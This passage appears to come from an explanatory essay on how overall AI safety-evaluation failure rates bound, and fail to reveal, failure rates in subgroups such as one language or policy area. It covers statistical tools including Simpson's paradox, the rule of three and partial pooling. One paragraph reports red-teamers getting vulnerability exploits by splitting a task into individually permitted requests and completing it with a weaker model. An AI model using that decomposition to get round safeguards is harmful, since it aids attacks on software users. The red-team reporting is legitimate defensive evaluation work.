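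Uneven detection also distorts positive findings. If the same monitor flags 1% of completions in each language and raises no false alarms, the true rates are about 1.1% in English and 10% in Hindi. These percentages are invented, but Anthropic reports that its automated behavioral audit, which is separate from the monitoring of internal use, has relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios and very long tasks. An audit that found no problems would therefore be weaker evidence about a team of agents working for days than about a short conversation.

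"No evidence of" claims can also have a narrow scope. Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic's example of a critical severity one is easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack, and effective across many tasks on a highly capable model. The claim does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and Anthropic added that it did not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

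The outside testers' results are more informative than the one-line claim. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to make the model reproduce exploits for known software vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in 10 sessions, the testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, and four of these sessions produced an exploit with help from a less capable model. This is a real case of collective harm. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help.

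### Claims with no quantifier

Some claims, such as "the model refuses harmful requests", have no quantifier. Linguists call these generics. Partee lists a generic operator alongside "always" and "mostly", so the sentence still has a restrictor (harmful requests) and a scope (the model refuses them), but it doesn't give a definite proportion.

Generics tolerate exceptions. "Birds fly" is true although penguins don't, and "ducks lay eggs" is true although only adult females do. So a generic doesn't strictly imply anything about a subset. "The model refuses harmful requests" might pass as a fair description of Fable 5.1 on the API, where 94.67% of responses to harmful prompts were harmless, but it wouldn't follow that the model refuses harmful requests about illegal drugs, the area responsible for most of its decline from Opus 5.

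Generics are also hard to refute. One failure disproves "the model refuses all harmful requests", but a defender of "the model refuses harmful requests" can call the same failure an exception. 10a Labs, another of Anthropic's outside testers, ran over 6,700 prompts and reported that "refusal behavior was consistently restrictive in cyber tasks". Without a count of refusals, a reader can't tell how many exceptions "consistently" allows.

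### How people reason with quantifiers

Readers don't always recognize valid inferences. *Monotonicity and the Complexity of Reasoning with Quantifiers* (Sippel and Szymanik, 2018) describes a 2005 experiment in which Bart Geurts and Frans van der Slik asked people to judge arguments about games. An argument of this type might be "Every pupil played against fewer than five visitors, and all the Danes were visitors, so every pupil played against fewer than five Danes." This argument and all those in the table are valid. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments for each pair of quantifiers.

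| First quantifier | With "more than" | With "fewer than" |
|---|---|---|
| At least | 96% | 53% |
| Every | 91% | 71% |
| Most | 91% | 62% |
| Some | 87% | 60% |
| No | 53% | 73% |
| At most | 38% | 36% |

People did worst with "at most", a common phrase in safety claims. They rejected valid arguments that used it more often than they accepted them. These people failed to accept a valid inference, whereas someone who applies an overall 5% limit to one language accepts an invalid one. The experiment also changed only the second noun ("visitors" to "Danes"), so it didn't test what happens when a reader narrows the first, such as from "the prompts" to "the Hindi prompts".

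Sippel and Szymanik model the results by starting from a score of 100 and subtracting a penalty for each reasoning step, with larger penalties for decreasing quantifiers. The model accounts for 88% of the variance in these twelve percentages, though they concede that the penalties may look chosen after the fact. It also predicts that narrowing the first noun is no harder than narrowing the second, which they offer as a hypothesis for future experiments.

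Decreasing quantifiers such as "few" are slow to process even when no inference is involved. In *Measuring the Cognitive Cost of Downward Monotonicity by Controlling for Negative Polarity*, Agmon, Loewenstein and Grodzinsky (2019) timed people as they judged whether sentences were true. "Few" is the negative counterpart of "many", as "small" is of "large", but it also reverses the direction of inference. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared negative quantifiers with expressions that contained negative adjectives but did not reverse inference. Negativity slowed people down, and decreasing quantifiers slowed them further. The cause is still debated; *Representational complexity and pragmatics cause the monotonicity effect* (Schlotterbeck, Ramotowska, van Maanen and colleagues, 2020) attributes the effect to both mental representation and pragmatics.

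Words like "ever" and "any" tend to appear with decreasing quantifiers, so they might help readers recognize which inferences are valid. Szabolcsi, Bott and McElree tested this in *The effect of negative polarity items on inference verification*. In one of their 48 stories, almost no campers "had a sunburn or caught a cold", and readers judged whether it was reasonable to say that almost no campers had caught a cold. Half of the stories included "ever" or "any". In three experiments, these words never made the inference easier, and they slowed reading. The inferences narrowed the scope and not the restrictor, so they correspond to narrowing what counts as a failure.

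Readers also infer more than a sentence strictly implies. A claim with "some" is underinformative when "all" would also be true. Sippel and Szymanik cite a study in which adults rejected true but underinformative statements 84% of the time. A reader who expects writers to be as informative as possible would take "rarely over-refused" to mean that the model sometimes refused benign requests, and would not guess that the rate on the API was 0%.

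## How bad a part can be when the overall rate is low

A subgroup's failure rate can be higher than the whole test set's, but the overall rate limits how much higher. In the invented test set, the subgroup of 50 prompts has a failure rate of 30%. That rate could not have been above 40%, because the whole set has only 20 failures.

### Deriving the limits

Let N be the number of prompts in the test set, r the overall failure rate and w the subgroup's share of the prompts. The test set has rN failures, and the subgroup has wN prompts. The subgroup can't have more failures than the test set, or more failures than prompts, so its failure rate is at most rN/(wN) = r/w, or 100% if r/w is above 1.

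For the lowest possible rate, put as many failures as possible outside the subgroup. There is room for (1 − w)N of them. If the test set has more failures than that, the remaining rN − (1 − w)N must be inside. Dividing by wN again gives:

max(0, (r − 1 + w)/w) ≤ subgroup's failure rate ≤ min(1, r/w)

A part's failure rate can reach either limit, because the total is the same whichever prompts failed. The lower limit is zero for most parts readers care about, and is above zero only when the failures in the whole set outnumber the prompts outside the part. For a part with 990 of the 1,000 prompts, it is 10/990, or about 1%, because the other 10 prompts can account for at most 10 of the 20 failures.

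Duncan and Davis published these limits in 1953. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) applies them to US elections, where a precinct's votes and racial makeup are known but not how each group voted. The limits assume nothing about voters, but they are usually wide. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) describes limits of this type as sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more information or assumptions.

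### What 5.33% leaves open

The table applies the upper limit to Fable 5.1's failure rates in Anthropic's single-turn test. It assumes that all languages and all policy areas have equal shares, which may not be true, and treats the published rates as exact.

| Part of the test set | Share | Highest possible rate, API (5.33% overall) | Highest possible rate, claude.ai (0.47% overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
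| One language | 1/7 | 37.3% | 3.3% |
| One policy area | 1/16 | 85.3% | 7.5% |
| One area in one language | 1/112 | 100% | 52.6% |

On the API, five of the 112 combinations of area and language could have failed on every prompt, and a sixth on 97% of prompts, without changing the average. The results do not show that this happened. One language could have a failure rate as high as 37%, but only if the other six had no failures.

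If the languages have equal shares of the prompts, the claude.ai average means that at most 3.3% of the Hindi prompts failed. But the drug counsellor in Delhi wanted to know about Hindi prompts on illegal substances, and more than half of those could have failed.

The overall rate also limits how many parts can be bad. On the API, only one of 16 equal areas could have a failure rate of 50% or more, because two such areas would bring the overall rate to at least 6.25%. Up to eight could have a rate of 10% or more.

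Knowing that some areas had low failure rates barely lowers the limit for the rest. Suppose child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating are three of the 16 areas, with the same failure rates as in Anthropic's separate tests (0.10%, 0.70% and 4.31%). Another area could still have had a failure rate of 80%. Finding an area with many failures lowers the limit more. If the rate for illegal substances were 40%, the limit for any other area would fall from 85% to 45%.

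Even separate rates for Hindi and for illegal substances would not answer the counsellor's question. Pollock (2007) points out in *Probable Probabilities* that even if we know how probable something is given Q and given R, its probability given both can still be anything from 0 to 1. For example, suppose a test set has 10 prompts in each of the 112 combinations, so it has 160 Hindi prompts and 70 about illegal substances. If each group has 10 failures, the rates are 6.25% and 14.3%. The 10 Hindi prompts about illegal substances could all have failed, accounting for every failure in both groups, or they could all have passed.

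### Working backwards from several totals

A reader might try to estimate the missing breakdown from several test sets. If the sets with more Hindi prompts have higher failure rates, the reader would fit a line to the results and extend it to a test set entirely in Hindi. Political scientists do this with election results and call it ecological regression.

Estimating one group's rate from a trend in overall rates can go badly wrong. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give the example of George Wallace, who ran for US president in 1968 on a segregationist platform. In North Carolina, he won more votes in counties with larger Black populations. Extending that trend to an all-Black county would suggest that Black voters preferred him. But in a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had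 voted said they had voted for Wallace. White voters in North Carolina supported him more strongly in counties where more Black people lived.

Test sets with more Hindi prompts might similarly contain harder prompts in every language. The line gives the right answer on average if the failure rates for Hindi prompts and for other prompts are both unrelated to the test set's size and its share of Hindi prompts. This is hard to check without separate failure rates for the two groups, which the reader doesn't have.

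Weaker assumptions can also narrow the range. Jiang and colleagues let each group's voting rate change with the racial makeup of the precinct, but only along a straight line. They collected 459 datasets in which the true answer was known. In the real datasets that met their criteria for using the method, it made the Duncan–Davis range about 45% narrower on average, and the narrower range contained the true answer more than 97% of the time. Someone with a single overall score can't use this method, because it needs results from many places with different mixes of groups.

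### How low the average would have to be

Suppose a buyer knows only the overall failure rate r and wants to be sure that the rate is at most ε in every subgroup with a share of w or more. The rate in such a subgroup can be as high as r/w, so r must be at most εw. For a limit of 1% in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the test set, the overall rate can be at most 0.05%, or one failure in 2,000 prompts. A test set of 1,000 prompts must therefore have no failures, since a single failure in a subgroup of 50 is a rate of 2%.

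By the same formula, a part must make up at least r/ε of the test set for an overall rate of r to guarantee that the part's own rate is no higher than ε. With the 0.47% from claude.ai and a limit of 5%, that minimum share is 9.4%. If all languages have equal shares, and all policy areas do too, each language is large enough (14.3%) but each policy area is too small (6.25%).

These requirements are so strict only because the buyer knows only the overall rate. An evaluator with the full results may find that every area meets a 5% limit even though the overall rate is 4%.

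### The worst part of a given size

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes a related method from machine learning for when nobody knows in advance which subgroup will matter. The method calculates a model's average loss in the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. Loss measures how badly the model did on each case. For a safety test, it could be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, so that the average loss is the failure rate.

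If any subset counts as a subpopulation, you can find the worst-case failure rate by ranking the cases from worst to best and averaging over the worst fraction α. In the invented test set, the worst 5% consists of the 20 failures and any 30 passes, so its failure rate is 40%, which is r/w again. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, prove the general formula, min(1, r/α), for models that are simply right or wrong on each case. For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy is wrong on every case in its worst 10%. Under this formula, a model with a lower average failure rate never has a higher worst-case rate, so the worst-case rate gives no information beyond the average.

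Li and colleagues make the method more useful by choosing features, such as language or topic, and considering only subpopulations that differ from the whole in their mix of those features. This excludes a subset made up only of failures, unless the features happen to pick it out. The table applies this to the invented test set, with subgroup membership as the only feature.

| Minimum share of the test set | Worst rate, any subset | Worst rate, using the feature |
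|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 30% |
| 10% | 20% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 10% | 7.9% |

In the 10% row, the worst subpopulation is the 50 prompts in the subgroup plus 50 typical prompts from outside it. The lower limits depend on the assumption that a user's prompts differ from the test set only in how many belong to the subgroup. If the user also asks mostly about one difficult topic, the true rate could be higher than the limit in the table. Adding topic as a feature would cover this case but would also raise the limits. With features detailed enough to identify every prompt and its result, the limits return to r/w.

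With many features, few cases share the same combination, so Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the loss from the features. They tested it on models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, using data from 4,788 patients. For the worst 5% of patients, the loss was up to six times the average.

They also compared four models that classify satellite images. All four were about 60% accurate on images from before 2014. One had the best average loss, but another, based on the image model CLIP, did best on the worst subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was 56% accurate and the others were 51% to 53%. On images from Africa, it was 38% accurate and the others were 31% to 33%. So the model that was most accurate on both sets of images could be identified from the worst-case figures, but not from average accuracy. Both experiments used graded losses,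 though, which carry more information than a pass or a fail.

A cap on how often any single case fails would also lower the limit. Zhai and colleagues imagine five classifiers, each 90% accurate, with at least four of the five right on every case. Picking one at random each time makes the failure rate in the worst 10% of cases 20% instead of 100%, because no case fails more than one time in five.

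### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Readers also use overall rates to choose between models. Suppose evaluators send the same prompts to two models, once each, and the first has the lower overall failure rate. That model must also have a lower rate in at least one part, however the test set is divided. If its rate were at least as high as the other model's in every part, its overall rate would be too.

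A model with a lower overall failure rate can still be worse in the part that matters to a particular reader. If one model fails on 20 prompts in the invented test set and another fails on 30, all of the first model's failures could be in the subgroup and none of the second's. The first model would then fail on 40% of the subgroup's prompts and the second on 0%.

Fable 5.1 did worse overall than Opus 5 on the API, but the two scored almost the same on Anthropic's separate test for suicide and self-harm, at 99.30% and 99.28%. Which model did better also varied between tests of malicious requests to agents. Fable 5.1 refused more of these requests than Opus 5 as a coding agent (90.3% compared with 83.6%), but fewer when operating a computer (85.71% compared with 93.75%).

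Model rankings often change like this in tests of ability. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of model pairs ranked in one order on science questions and in the opposite order on questions about art and sports.

An overall comparison can also hide damage from a change to a single model. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The overall results showed no such effect, but when the researchers separated the questions by context, they found significant declines on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. They connect this to Simpson's paradox, but in the strongest form of that paradox, every part changes in the opposite direction from the total, which can't happen if the mix of questions stays the same. If they asked the same questions before and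 after the training, gains elsewhere must have offset the declines.

### Simpson's paradox

When two models receive different mixes of prompts, the one with the lower overall failure rate can be worse in every part. In this invented example, each model answers 1,000 prompts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine prompts | 9 failures in 900 (1%) | 1 failure in 200 (0.5%) |
| Hard prompts | 20 failures in 100 (20%) | 120 failures in 800 (15%) |
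| All prompts | 29 failures in 1,000 (2.9%) | 121 failures in 1,000 (12.1%) |

Model B fails less often than model A on both routine and hard prompts, but its overall failure rate is about four times as high because 80% of its prompts were hard, compared with 10% of model A's. A company that knows model B is better with hard prompts could easily send it most of them, and then find that model B causes most of the incidents.

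The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces the paradox to papers by Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Yule in 1903, though its name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The paradox appeared in early Covid-19 data, where a larger share of people with known cases died in Italy than in China overall, but within every age group the share was larger in China.

A fair comparison of the two models uses the same mix of prompts for both. With 90% routine prompts, model A's overall rate would be 2.9% and model B's 1.95%. With 20% routine prompts, the rates would be 16.2% and 12.1%. Model B has the lower rate with any shared mix because it is better on both kinds of prompt. If each model were better on one kind, their ranking would depend on the mix, and a buyer would want a mix that resembles their own use.

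The mix of questions affects the overall score most when a model's results are uneven across subject areas. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 benchmarks and removed questions from overrepresented areas. Overall scores changed substantially on benchmarks where performance varied a lot between areas and stayed fairly stable on the others.

A complete reversal is also impossible, whatever the mixes, if one model does better on its worst part than the other does on its best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which reversals occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. It adds that this rate may not apply to real data, which researchers can divide in many ways.

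Dividing the data again can even reverse the result a second time. Suppose the hard prompts in the example are in two languages:

| Hard prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 failures in 10 (0%) | 70 failures in 700 (10%) |
| Hindi | 20 failures in 90 (22%) | 50 failures in 100 (50%) |
| Both languages | 20 failures in 100 (20%) | 120 failures in 800 (15%) |

Model A is now better at hard prompts in both languages, although model B is better at hard prompts overall. Going by these figures, model A is the better choice for someone with a hard question in Hindi.

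## What zero failures in a sample shows about a subgroup

If a model has no failures on a test set, it has none on any subgroup of that set. But a clinic in Seoul will send the model Korean prompts that the evaluators didn't test. The fewer prompts the evaluators tested, the less a result of zero failures shows about untested ones, and they tested fewer in a subgroup than in the whole test set.

### The rule of three

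Suppose evaluators draw n prompts independently and at random from all the prompts of some kind, and send each one once. Let p be the true failure rate, the rate they would find if they could test every prompt of that kind. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%:

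(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred", Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths or even no complications. They took it from a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

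| Prompts tested, all passing | Upper 95% bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |

If 3,000 prompts all pass and 30 of them belong to one subgroup, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for the whole set and 9.5% for the subgroup.

The 95% describes the method, which gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes a short proof that also covers samples with failures. After k failures, the bound is the highest rate at which k or fewer failures would have at least a 5% chance. If the true rate is above the bound, a count as low as the one observed had less than a 5% chance of occurring. For one failure in 30 prompts, the bound is 14.9%.

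Whether a clean result is good enough therefore depends on the failure rate that can be tolerated. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an automated evaluator on 20 components and found no false admissions, which gives an upper bound of 13.91% on the false-admission rate. The evaluator passed because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20% in advance. It would have failed with a tolerance of 10%.

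In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures how well a result of zero failures distinguishes between two possible failure rates, one twice the other. Kaur divides the probability of zero failures at the higher rate by the probability at the lower rate, so a value near 1 means that the result hardly distinguishes them. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, Kaur's formula gives 0.86 after 30 prompts with no failures and less than one in a million after 3,000.

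A single failure matters more in a small subgroup. Kaur finds that, on a logarithmic scale, with the same two rates and 520 prompts, zero failures would be 1.4 times as strong evidence as one failure. With 30 prompts, one failure would be about 3.6 times as strong as zero failures.

### Checking many subgroups at once

Suppose a test set has 3,360 prompts, 30 for each of the 112 combinations of policy area and language, and a reader applies the 9.5% bound to every combination with no failures. If the true failure rate were 10% in every combination, each would have a 4.2% chance (0.9³⁰) of having no failures in its 30 prompts. The reader could expect to find about five such combinations, and the bound would be too low for all of them.

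The 9.5% bound is reliable for a combination that someone chose before seeing the results, like the drug counsellor's. A reader who searches through 112 combinations has 112 chances to be misled. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) explain the general problem in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34% with eight independent tests and 64% with 20.

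The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the 112 comparisons, so each bound has at most a 0.05/112, or about 0.045%, chance of being too low. For 30 clean prompts, the bound becomes 1 − (0.05/112)^(1/30), or about 23%. The chance that any of the bounds is too low is then at most 5%.

The evaluator can skip the correction if she decides beforehand to claim a failure rate of at most 9.5% in every combination, and to make that claim only if all 3,360 prompts pass. If some combination had a true failure rate above 9.5%, its 30 prompts would have less than a 5% chance of all passing, so she would make the false claim less than 5% of the time. But a single failure would stop her from making the claim about any combination. With the correction, she could still report a limit of 23% for each combination with no failures.

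Corrections can also weaken the evidence for a difference between subgroups. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, found 6 safety failures in 72 cases with one setup and 1 in 72 with the plain version. If the setups were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. After a Holm correction (a refinement of Bonferroni) for the other safety comparisons, the figure was 58%. The paper therefore treats the gap as a hypothesis for further testing.

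### What a margin of error covers

Anthropic gives Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on the API as 94.67% (± 0.73%). That margin applies to the average, so we can't infer from it that the rate for Hindi, or for illegal substances, is probably between 93.94% and 95.40%.

The usual 95% margin for a failure rate r among N independent prompts is 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/N). The formula uses only the overall rate and the number of prompts, so the margin is the same wherever the failures fall. For the invented test set, it gives 2% ± 0.87 percentage points, although one subgroup has a failure rate of 30%. With ten times as many prompts and the same pattern of failures, the margin would shrink to 0.27 points, but the subgroup's rate would still be 30%.

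The margin slightly changes the limits that an average places on its parts. At the upper end of Anthropic's margin, the overall failure rate is 6.06%, so if the seven languages have equal shares, any one of them could have a rate as high as 42%, compared with 37% at the central figure.

An interval for part of a test set has to be calculated from that part's own results, and it is usually wider than the interval for the whole set. In *PresenceBench*, human raters found 13 failures in 360 safety cases, a rate of 3.61% with a 95% interval from 1.94% to 6.10%. Claude had 3 of these failures in 90 cases, a rate of 3.33% with an interval from 0.69% to 9.43%.

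In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses with one of two possible outcomes, such as pass or fail. They write that benchmarks typically report these proportions without confidence intervals.

### Small samples and the normal approximation

The ± formula uses a normal approximation, which assumes the average follows a bell curve. This works well with thousands of prompts but badly with 30, especially when failures are rare. With no failures, r is 0 and so is the margin, so even a result from three prompts would look certain.

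*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the approximation on simulated evaluations with known true scores. ("CLT" is the central limit theorem, the mathematical result behind the bell curve.) With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all scores as equally likely. It describes intervals from the exact method, known as Clopper–Pearson, as safe but wider than necessary.

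| 95% interval for the failure rate | No failures in 30 | One failure in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −3.1% to 9.8% |
| Wilson | 0% to 11.4% | 0.6% to 16.7% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 0.1% to 11.2% | 0.8% to 16.7% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 11.6% | 0.1% to 17.2% |

The exact upper limit for no failures is 11.6% here, not 9.5%, because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The three better methods give nearly the same result, so avoiding the first method matters much more than choosing among the other three.

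Two results in Anthropic's September card resemble the two problems with the normal approximation. Fable 5.1's child-safety score is 99.90% (± 0.15%), a range that extends past 100%. The older Fable 5's score is "100%" with no margin, although the model could still fail on prompts outside the test.

Even a large test set can have parts too small to show much on their own. Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat each sub-task separately, because results from different sub-tasks don't come from a single distribution. FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 300 difficult math problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

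### Related prompts

The rule of three also requires the n prompts to be independent, but prompts in the same subgroup often have a common origin. Evaluators may write ten versions of one request, or translate it into several languages. If the versions always pass or fail together, they count as one observation.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how closely results within a group agree. A standard error measures how much an average would vary from sample to sample, and a 95% margin is about twice as large. On MGSM, which has 250 math questions, each in ten languages, the standard error was 0.86 points when Miller treated all 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 points when he grouped the translations of each question. The 2,500 questions were therefore about as informative as 700 independent ones. Grouping questions about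 the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test (DROP) but raised it by 10% on another (RACE-H).

Counting translated copies as independent prompts can make the bound too low for the whole test set and for a policy area, but not for one area in one language. Suppose the 3,360 prompts are 480 different requests, each in seven languages, and the seven versions of a request always pass or fail together. If none fail, the bound for the whole set is 0.62%, compared with 0.09% for 3,360 independent prompts. For the 210 prompts in one policy area, it is 9.5% instead of 1.4%, because the area has only 30 different requests. For one area in one language, it is 9.5% either way, because none of those 30 prompts is a translation of another.

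*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures the effect of using variants of the same question. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 math problems to see how much a small model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they were ten variants each of ten templates. With ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

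According to a standard formula, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per source and ρ is the correlation between prompts from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the math templates. With that value, a subgroup of 30 prompts made up of ten variants each of three templates would give about as much information as four independent prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate after zero failures would be about 53%. This figure is rough, and safety prompts may be less alike than math variants. On SWE-bench Verified, whose coding tasks come from 12 software projects, ρ was typically only 0.034.

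Better statistics can't always make up for a lack of sources. Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered intervals missed their target coverage in small samples. Qiu resampled whole projects to estimate how much the coding score would vary. When all 40 tasks came from a single project, the intervals almost never contained the true score, because one project gives no information about how projects differ. He got much better intervals by estimating those differences from other systems' earlier results.

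Sending each prompt several times also creates groups, so 300 responses to 30 prompts are not 300 independent results. *evalci* (2026), a software library, handles clustered errors and corrections for multiple comparisons, but it requires the result for each prompt, not just a published average.

### Borrowing evidence from other subgroups

The bounds so far use only the subgroup's own results, which arguably wastes evidence. If a model has passed thousands of prompts in six other languages, a 9.5% failure rate in Hindi seems less likely than 30 Hindi prompts alone would suggest. The correlation between translations makes the overall average less certain, but it also means that English results give some information about Hindi.

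Hierarchical models use this information. They treat the subgroups' true failure rates as draws from a common distribution, and estimate each rate from both the subgroup's own results and that distribution. This method, called partial pooling, gives estimates that lie between each subgroup's observed rate and the common average.

In one simple version, the true rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for a model's reliability in different subdomains. It has a mean μ and a strength ν, and a higher ν means that the subgroups are more alike. For a subgroup with k failures in n prompts, the estimate is

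(μν + k) / (ν + n)

This is the failure rate the subgroup would have if it contained ν extra prompts that failed at the average rate. With μ = 2% and ν = 100, the estimates are:

| Subgroup's results | Its own failure rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 30 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 3 failures in 30 | 10% | 3.8% |
| 30 failures in 300 | 10% | 8.0% |
| 15 failures in 50 | 30% | 11.3% |

For the subgroup with no failures in 30 prompts, the Bayesian counterpart of the 95% bound is 3.6%, far below 9.5%. But the model already gives a bound of 4.7% before anyone tests a prompt from the subgroup, because it assumes that nearly all subgroups have failure rates close to 2%. The 30 prompts without a failure lower that bound by only about one percentage point, so most of the drop from 9.5% comes from the assumption that this subgroup resembles the others.

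The last row of the table shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. Its counts are the same as those of the subgroup in the invented test set. The model assigns almost no probability to a true rate of 30%, so the pooled estimate is little more than a third of the rate observed in the subgroup.

In practice, analysts estimate μ and ν from the data. If the subgroups' results differ widely, ν comes out low and the model pools less. With ν = 10, the estimate for 15 failures in 50 would be 25%. Gelman and colleagues illustrate strong pooling with a study of test coaching at eight schools. The estimated benefit at one school was 28 points, with a standard error of 15. Chance could explain the differences among the schools, so the model reduced that estimate to 11 points.

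They also argue that partial pooling usually makes corrections like Bonferroni unnecessary, because it pulls extreme results toward the average instead of widening every interval. In 1,000 simulations based on the eight schools, separate estimates produced at least one statistically significant difference between schools 47% of the time, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model, which uses partial pooling. But the simulated effects came from a normal distribution, as the model assumed, so no school was very different from the rest.

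AI evaluators have adopted the approach for the same reasons. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and say it needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons. *DEPART* (2026) applies a hierarchical model to results across languages and benchmarks, where many combinations have only one trial. NIST found that a related type of model gave narrower intervals than simpler methods but required additional assumptions.

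How useful partial pooling is depends on which error matters more. A researcher comparing schools may mainly want to avoid reporting differences that aren't real. A safety evaluator may worry more about missing a subgroup with a high failure rate, and partial pooling gives such a subgroup a lower estimated rate than its own results show. The effect is strongest for subgroups with few prompts, because their results get the least weight.

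An analyst can make the assumption that subgroups are similar more plausible by adding information about them. For example, a statistical model could pull the estimate for a language toward the estimates for languages with similar amounts of training text, instead of toward the overall average. The analyst then only has to assume that those languages have similar failure rates, but even that can be wrong if the AI model's safety training covered only some of them.

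If no subgroup has any failures, the results give little information about how much the subgroups differ, and the estimates depend heavily on the prior, the distribution of failure rates that the analyst assumes before seeing the results. Even priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. For no failures in 30 prompts, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 3.1%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 1.6%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a prior based on all the available information instead. For a new model in a rarely tested language, that information may be mostly results from other languages.

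## When a part can be expected to resemble the whole

Partial pooling starts from the assumption that subgroups have similar failure rates, which is then adjusted as results come in. Someone who applies an overall rate to an untested subgroup makes a similar assumption but has no results to correct it with. This can still be reasonable, because most large subsets of a test set have nearly the same failure rate as the whole set.

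### Most large subsets are typical

Suppose a test set has 10,000 prompts and 100 of them fail, a rate of 1%. An evaluator picks 100 prompts at random. This sample will contain one failure on average. It will contain three or fewer about 98% of the time, and more than five only about 0.05% of the time.

A random draw gives every subset of 100 prompts the same chance, so these figures also give the share of subsets with each failure rate. Only about 5 in 10,000 subsets have a failure rate above 5%. Of the more than 10²⁴¹ subsets, only one consists entirely of failures. Larger subsets tend to stay closer to the overall rate. Among subsets of 1,000 prompts, about 97% have a failure rate between 0.4% and 1.6%.

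Pollock proves a general version for infinite sets, which he calls the law of large numbers for proportions. Suppose a proportion p of an infinite set has some property. For any margin around p, however narrow, and any percentage below 100, however high, there is a size above which at least that percentage of the finite subsets have a proportion within the margin.

These results don't let anyone deduce the failure rate in a particular part. The fallacy of division is the mistake of concluding that something must be true of the parts because it is true of the whole, as in "this orchestra is a hundred years old, so its violinists are too". Likewise, a 1% failure rate is a property of the whole set of prompts, and not necessarily of each part. The counting argument supports only the weaker claim that 1% is a sensible guess for a part's rate.

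### The overall rate as a default

Philosophers call the step from a known frequency to a probability, usually one about an individual, "direct inference". If 5% of dogs have fleas and you know nothing else relevant about your neighbor's dog, you might put the chance that it has fleas at 5%.

Pollock defends a version that goes from a set to a narrower set, which is the inference readers of evaluation reports make. If a proportion r of Bs are As, it is reasonable to expect that a proportion r of the Bs that are also Cs are As. The inference is defeasible, meaning new information can overturn it. His example is a 20-year-old male driver in Maryland with a 7% chance of an accident in a year. Nobody would change the 7% on learning that the driver's girlfriend is named Martha.

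His argument has two steps. First, almost all subsets of B have a rate very close to r. Second, when almost all members of a class have some feature, it is reasonable to expect a given member to have it, unless more specific information suggests otherwise. Here the class is the subsets of B, so with no such information, it is reasonable to expect a given subset to have a rate very close to r.

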